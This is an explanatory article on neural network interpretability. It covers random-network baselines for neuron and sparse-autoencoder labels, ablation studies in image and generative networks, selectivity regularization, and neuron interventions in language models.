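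Searching many neurons for the best one also raises the top score by chance. If 1,000 neurons unrelated to lamps were tested on 100 photographs, half of which show a lamp, each neuron should be right about 50% of the time, give or take 5 percentage points. The best of them would probably score about 66%, about the same as the neuron that responds to brightness.

Researchers can distinguish these two neurons by testing them on new photographs. The neuron that matched by chance falls back to about 50%, while the brightness neuron stays at 65% because lamps are more often bright at the top. But this test can't distinguish the brightness neuron from one that learned about lamps in training. To do that, researchers have to run the same search on a network with the same layout but random weights.

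### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

The same problem affects the directions found by sparse autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared several versions of Pythia networks with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights:

- the ordinary trained network
- networks with new random weights, with or without the trained numbers that represent each token
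- the network as it was before its first training step
- a control, which was the trained network but with each token replaced by different random numbers every time it occurred.

The researchers trained autoencoders on each version and took 100 directions from each autoencoder. A language model described what activated each direction. The researchers then gave the same model texts with certain tokens marked and tested whether it could use the description to classify the marks as correct, meaning they were on the tokens that activated the direction.

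In the largest network, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest networks, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. This may explain why Bricken and colleagues, who used a one-layer network, found that such scores separated trained from random networks.

The control helps explain the high scores. The word "lamp" normally enters a network as the same list of numbers each time. Random weights change this list in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction that fires on "lamp". In the control, the word has no fixed list of numbers, so there is no consistent pattern for the autoencoder to find. A good description of a direction that fires on "lamp" in a random network therefore shows only that the text contains the word.

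The study offers two possible explanations for why random networks behave like this. Language may already consist of many rare, overlapping concepts, and random layers may mostly preserve this structure. Alternatively, random layers may strengthen the structure or even create it. Both explanations are plausible in small artificial examples, but the study does not establish which is right for Pythia. It also cites a chess experiment in which autoencoders found considerably more structure in trained networks than in random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or correspond to a single token, so a random network has less structure to preserve.

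There was one clear difference between trained and random networks. The researchers measured how widely each direction's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

entropy = −(sum over all tokens of *p* × log₂ *p*)

*p* is a token's share of the direction's total activation. A direction that fires only on "lamp" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on "lamp", "candle", "torch" and "lantern" has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks. It was generally lower in the random networks and didn't rise in the same way, so their directions mostly stood for one or a few tokens. A direction that fires on unrelated tokens would also have high entropy, as the control did, so entropy doesn't measure how abstract a concept is. But it did show a difference between the trained and random networks that the scores for descriptions didn't.

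### What a trained network must add

Another useful comparison is to train the network normally but keep part of the autoencoder random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In the first, the autoencoder's directions stayed at their random starting points. In the second, they could move only a limited distance from those points. In the third, the weights that determine which inputs activate each direction stayed random.

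| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions fit | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few directions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Rebuilding the activations (share of variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Some of these comparisons are less strict than they sound, because directions with limited freedom could still turn by up to 37 degrees. Training could therefore supply more than a third of a direction's squared length. Even so, a full set of learned directions should have scored higher by a wider margin if these tests measured how well an autoencoder finds a network's concepts.

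Korznikov and colleagues checked this on artificial activations, where the right answer was known. They made the activations from 3,200 directions in a layer of only 100 numbers, with about 20 directions present at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the directions they found were among the most common. All four designs rebuilt the activations about equally well, accounting for 71% of the variance.

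In the scene network, by contrast, an object's usefulness was a better predictor than its frequency of how many neurons detected it. An autoencoder is trained to rebuild activations, and rebuilding a common direction reduces the total error more than rebuilding a rare one, so much of a direction's usefulness comes from being common. How much frequency matters therefore depends on the task, and a network that learns to reproduce its input should favour common things much more than one that learns to name scenes.

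A neuron in a scene network should first outperform the best neuron that the same search finds in a network with random weights, on photographs that played no part in the search. Le and colleagues' face neuron scored 81.7%, well above the 67.0% for the best neuron with random weights, but they tested it on the photographs they had used to choose it. The infant network had neurons for slightly less than half of the object classes, clearly more than the roughly 28% found with random weights.

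But even equal scores wouldn't prove that training had added nothing. A random neuron might detect lamps by their brightness and a trained one by their shape, and both could score 65%. Testing them on images of switched-off lamps and of bright windows above dark sofas would show the difference. In the random language networks, measuring how widely a direction's activation was spread over tokens served a similar purpose.

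## Whether the network uses the concepts its neurons respond to

A neuron can detect lamps perfectly and still have no effect on what the network does. If the next layer gives the neuron a weight of zero in every sum, its activation changes nothing. Two lamp neurons can also cancel each other out. If both have an activation of 3 and their weights are 1 and −1, their contributions add up to zero. In both cases, someone recording activations will find an excellent lamp detector that the network doesn't use.

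Precision, recall and IoU describe a neuron's activations, so they can't show whether it meets Freiesleben's second condition, that removing the neuron changes the concept's role in the predictions. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese criticize interpretability researchers for routinely using statistics about how a network behaves to support claims about what an intervention would do, and for rarely testing whether this is valid.

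The usual intervention is ablation. Researchers measure how well the network does a task, set one neuron's activation to zero for every input, and measure again. If the network does worse, it was relying on the neuron for something. Researchers also need to remove neurons or directions at random for comparison, because removing almost any part of a network may make it somewhat worse at the task.

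### Small losses overall, large losses for single classes

Early ablation results seemed to count against the idea that networks use their concept detectors. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues removed neurons from image networks and measured the loss in overall accuracy. Some of these neurons were highly class-selective, meaning they responded much more to one of the classes the network had to name than to the others. Removing them reduced accuracy no more than removing other neurons did. Morcos and colleagues warned that trying to understand networks through such neurons might be misleading.

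In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues confirmed the result but thought overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They removed neurons one at a time from networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, which has 365 kinds of scene, and recorded the change in accuracy for every class. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

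The two findings are compatible because there are 365 classes. Each has the same number of test photographs, so overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. Losing 23 points on one class lowers that average by only 23 / 365 = 0.06 points. A few classes also improved slightly when a neuron was missing, which offset some of the loss.

For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing that neuron alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes makes any damage look large, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with random directions. They rotated the layer's outputs, set one of the rotated values to zero and rotated the result back. The largest drop for any class was generally smaller for random directions than for neurons, so the size of the drops isn't just a result of picking the worst class.

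They also tested whether a neuron's concepts predict which class loses the most accuracy when the neuron is removed. A simple classifier made this prediction from the neuron's IoU with each of about 1,200 concepts. After training on neurons from three copies of the network, it was right for 38.7% of neurons in two other copies, which had started from different random weights. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right 0.3% of the time. A neuron's match with "bed" therefore gives some information about what the network uses it for. But selectivity for the scene classes predicted the class almost as well (38.1%), and combining the measures hardly helped (39.1%).

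### Snow and ski resorts

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a different network, VGG-16, which they had also trained to name 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 neurons. For each kind of scene, they found the neurons whose removal most reduced the network's ability to tell it from the others. The four most important neurons for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, although the training photographs had no object labels.

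Removing those four neurons lowered the accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Guessing would score 50%, so the network lost more than half of its lead over guessing. Feucht and Bau report that removing the snow neuron alone lowered accuracy by 9% to 10%. The table shows Bau and colleagues' results for removing larger groups.

| Neurons removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Naming all 365 scenes |
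|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| *Guessing* | 50% | 0.27% |

Bau and colleagues ranked the neurons on the training photographs and measured the drops in accuracy on other photographs, so the drops can't come just from selecting neurons that happened to matter for the test pictures. The results for ski resorts were typical. On average, removing the 20 most important neurons for a class left an accuracy of 53.0% on that class, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

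This is good evidence that the network uses the snow neuron to recognise ski resorts, but weaker evidence that it uses the neuron to detect *snow*. Setting the neuron's activation to zero only affects photographs on which it fires. A neuron that fired on any large white area would also fire on most ski slopes, so removing it could harm ski resort recognition just as much. Ablation shows that a neuron matters to a task, but researchers still need to test precision and recall to find out whether its label is right.

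Bau and colleagues also found that the neurons that matched concepts best tended to be important for many classes, while those important for only one class or none matched less well. One would expect this if the network builds up scenes from objects, since a snow detector, for example, could plausibly help with several kinds of winter scene.

### Removing trees and adding doors

A network that makes pictures allows a more direct test, because the concept can appear in or disappear from its output. Bau and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture and learns, without labels, to make its pictures resemble a collection of photographs.

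In a network that generates pictures of kitchens, researchers found a neuron that is active wherever a lamp shade appears in the finished picture. Its activation helps produce the lamp shade. The neuron can't be detecting the lamp shade, because the picture doesn't exist yet when the neuron becomes active.

In a network that generates outdoor pictures of churches, turning off 20 neurons associated with trees removed more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. Where a tree had hidden part of a building, the new picture showed that part.

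Bau and colleagues also switched on 20 door neurons at chosen places in the picture. Doors appeared in sensible locations, such as where there had been a window, but not in the sky or on a tree. The same activations produced doors of different sizes and styles in different places. Later layers combine the door neurons' activations with information about the surroundings, which affects whether a door appears and what it looks like.

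Trees disappear without the tree neurons, which is evidence that these neurons have something to do with trees. Each experiment used 20 neurons, so the results do not show that a single neuron controls trees or doors. They also provide little evidence about detection, because a neuron can help to draw a door without recognising one.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can show that a trained network relies on selective neurons, but not that it had to learn them in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the selectivity of all the neurons during training. They measured it with an index that is almost the same as the formula Gale and colleagues examined in AlexNet:

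SI = (μ<sub>max</sub> − μ<sub>rest</sub>) / (μ<sub>max</sub> + μ<sub>rest</sub> + ε)

Here μ<sub>max</sub> is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ<sub>rest</sub> is its average for the other classes. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero if the neuron never fires. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has an index of 0.5.

Training normally adjusts a network's weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Leavitt and Morcos added selectivity to the loss:

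loss = −Σ *y*<sub>c</sub> log(*ŷ*<sub>c</sub>) − α × (mean SI)

The first part is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. The sum runs over all classes, *y*<sub>c</sub> is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and *ŷ*<sub>c</sub> is the probability the network assigns to class *c*. For the second part, the researchers averaged the index within each layer and then across layers, so that layers with many neurons wouldn't dominate. They left out the output layer because it has to be selective.

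α controls whether training favours more or less selective neurons, and how strongly. With α = −2, a mean selectivity index of 0.5 adds 1 to the loss, while a mean of 0.2 adds only 0.4, so training favours less selective neurons. A positive α favours more selective ones.

Reducing selectivity raised the accuracy of the ResNet18 network on Tiny ImageNet by over 2%. Reducing it by a factor of 2.5 in a similar network on CIFAR-10 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20, which left almost none, lowered accuracy by only about 2%. When Leavitt and Morcos increased selectivity even slightly, accuracy fell significantly in every network and on every dataset they tried. They trained each version 20 times from different random starting points, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

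The networks might have kept their selectivity by moving it from single neurons to combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos checked by searching for the most selective combinations, and found that the pressure against selectivity had made these less selective too.

These results are strong evidence against the view that an image network *needs* class-selective neurons, but they don't show that an ordinary network makes no use of the ones it has. A network learns another way to do the task when its training discourages selectivity, yet the bed neuron in Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet still affects how that network classifies bedrooms.

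The experiment also measures selectivity for the classes in the training labels, not for unlabelled concepts. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when a photograph contains a lamp and 0 when it doesn't, and lamps appear in half of the photographs of every class. The neuron detects lamps perfectly, but its average activation is 0.5 for every class, so its index is 0. In real photographs, lamps are more common in bedrooms than on streets, which would raise the index somewhat. Still, penalizing class selectivity could leave many accurate object detectors in place if the objects appear in many classes. Testing whether networks can do without lamp neurons would require penalizing selectivity for lamps in the loss.

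### Concepts shared by several neurons

If several neurons carry the same concept, removing them one at a time can make each look unimportant. Suppose two neurons each output 3 when there is a lamp, and a neuron in the next layer fires when their sum is above 2. If either one is removed, the sum drops to 3 and the later neuron still fires. A researcher who tested them this way would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would eliminate the later neuron's response to lamps.

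Leavitt and Morcos give this as a possible reason why earlier studies disagreed. They cite Amjad and colleagues, who, like Morcos and colleagues, found that removing selective neurons one at a time did little harm, but who also found that selectivity appeared beneficial when they removed neurons cumulatively.

Zhou and colleagues also removed neurons in groups, building each group by repeatedly adding the neuron whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five neurons lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups made almost no difference. The way a network is trained affects how much its neurons share the work of recognizing a class. When they trained the last convolutional layer with dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training, removing any single neuron from the finished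 network reduced accuracy on particular classes much less.

Radford and colleagues found a sentiment neuron, and fixing its value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Donnelly and Roegiest later found that removing the neuron had no clear effect on performance. Redundancy might also explain how both results can hold. If the network can also get sentiment from other neurons, this one can be enough to change the output without being necessary for the task.

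Retraining after an ablation makes the test stricter, because the network can develop a substitute for the removed neurons. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this test, which checks whether the network needs the neurons to *learn* a concept, from ablation without retraining, which checks whether it needs them to *use* information it already has. The concept was the agent of a sentence, the person or thing that performs the action. Without retraining, removing agent neurons lowered the score by 9.4% in GPT-2 Small but by only 0.8% in GPT-2 Medium, which has almost three times as many weights. The larger network may have had more backups, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

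### Effects outside the top examples

Even if a neuron matters, its effect may come mostly from inputs nobody looked at when naming it. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image network trained on ImageNet. They removed each neuron in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 test photographs. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly each one activated the neuron, and calculated what share of the neuron's total effect came from the top-ranked ones.

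| Photographs with the highest activations | Average share of the neuron's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% |
| Top 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% |

A photograph in the top 15 has more than eight times the effect of an average one. But 15 photographs are so few that together they account for about 0.25% of the neuron's total effect. Some popular labelling methods use only 15 or 100 photographs.

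Oikarinen and Weng counted a change in either direction as part of a neuron's effect, so making a prediction worse counted as much as making it better. Tiny changes across thousands of photographs therefore add up instead of cancelling out, which probably makes the effect look more evenly spread across photographs than the useful part of it is. Even allowing for this, a label based on the top 15 photographs leaves most of the neuron's effect unexamined.

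Neuron 136 in ResNet-50's last group of layers shows how judging a neuron by its top photographs can mislead. It responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to animals that look like dogs at lower ones. Someone who looked only at the photographs that activate it most would call it a snow neuron and would be surprised when removing it changed the network's answers about dogs.

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "dog" and "pet". To test a description, they use it to predict the neuron's activations on new photographs, replace the real activations with the predictions, and measure how much the network's loss changes. A score of 1 means the loss stays the same, and 0 means the description does no better than using the neuron's average activation. Their descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods. This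 test is more demanding than checking whether a label fits the pictures that activate the neuron most, because a description scores well only if it captures the activations that affect the network's answers.

### Switching neurons off in language models

In language models, setting activations to zero can also overstate what neurons do. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows this with questions about capital cities. Yavuz chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, that had a large effect when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 cut the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The same neurons also mattered for new questions about capitals. By the usual standards, these neurons would seem to store knowledge about capitals.

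Then Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, and the preference hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation of only 0.12. Setting them to zero removed something the model always relies on, so the effect doesn't show that these neurons have anything to do with the content of a particular question. The problem is probably smaller for AlexNet and VGG-16, where zero is an ordinary activation because the activation function turns every negative sum into zero.

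Yavuz's second experiment started from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. In the demonstration, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but without 18 of its neurons it answered "Simba". Yavuz wrote similar questions that require two steps, such as finding the country with the Eiffel Tower and then its capital, and gave them to three smaller models. For each question a model could answer, he chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had when the model answered only the first step. The models then preferred the answer to the first step, such as "France" instead of "Paris", in 28 of 32 cases. Changing 12 random neurons in the same way never had this effect.

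Yavuz tested all 4,096 (2<sup>12</sup>) subsets of the 12 neurons. In eight of the 28 successful cases, changing a single neuron was enough to change the model's preference. In 17 of the 28, either of two groups with no neuron in common could change it, which is direct evidence that no one group was indispensable. This happened mostly when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, though Yavuz describes that pattern as exploratory.

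These results don't establish that the neurons are detectors for "Simba" or "France". Activations copied from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect came from disrupting the model and not from supplying the first answer. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post about Gemma-2-2B, reports that small sets of neurons can have large effects on an answer, but that their role is often something like selecting an answer or suppressing generic words. Such neurons affect the output without representing any concept in the question.

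Other experiments link groups of neurons to kinds of task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 46 tasks in six models and removed the neurons that seemed to matter most for each task. Removing neurons selected on one language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but affected tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Without the language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but their reasoning stayed largely intact. Without the neurons for physical reasoning, they reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. These results rule out general damage as an explanation, but they concern language as a whole, which is a much broader category than a concept like "lamp".

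Arora and colleagues traced a model's circuit for answering questions about state capitals. Small sets of neurons in the circuit handled specific steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the model's answer.

*ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina et al., 2026) also studies neurons for particular concepts. It finds these neurons with a method from research on steering, in which people change activations to influence what a model writes. The neurons for a concept such as "cat" are fairly stable across models and datasets. Concepts that people consider similar tend to share more of these neurons. The resulting pattern of similarities agrees with human judgements about as well as people agree with one another, and better than the pattern from sparse autoencoder features does.

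The comparison with human judgements is strong evidence that the neurons reflect how concepts relate to each other, but it relies on inspecting the neurons, not on switching them off or amplifying them. Even if a method comes from research on steering, the neurons it finds may not all be useful for steering.

Researchers who want a language model to produce less abuse often look for neurons associated with toxic text and change their activations. *Redefining Experts* argues that this work confuses neurons that detect toxic text with neurons that generate it. A neuron that fires reliably on an insult in the prompt may have little influence on whether the model writes one in reply. The paper also found signals from whole layers to be more robust than signals from single neurons.
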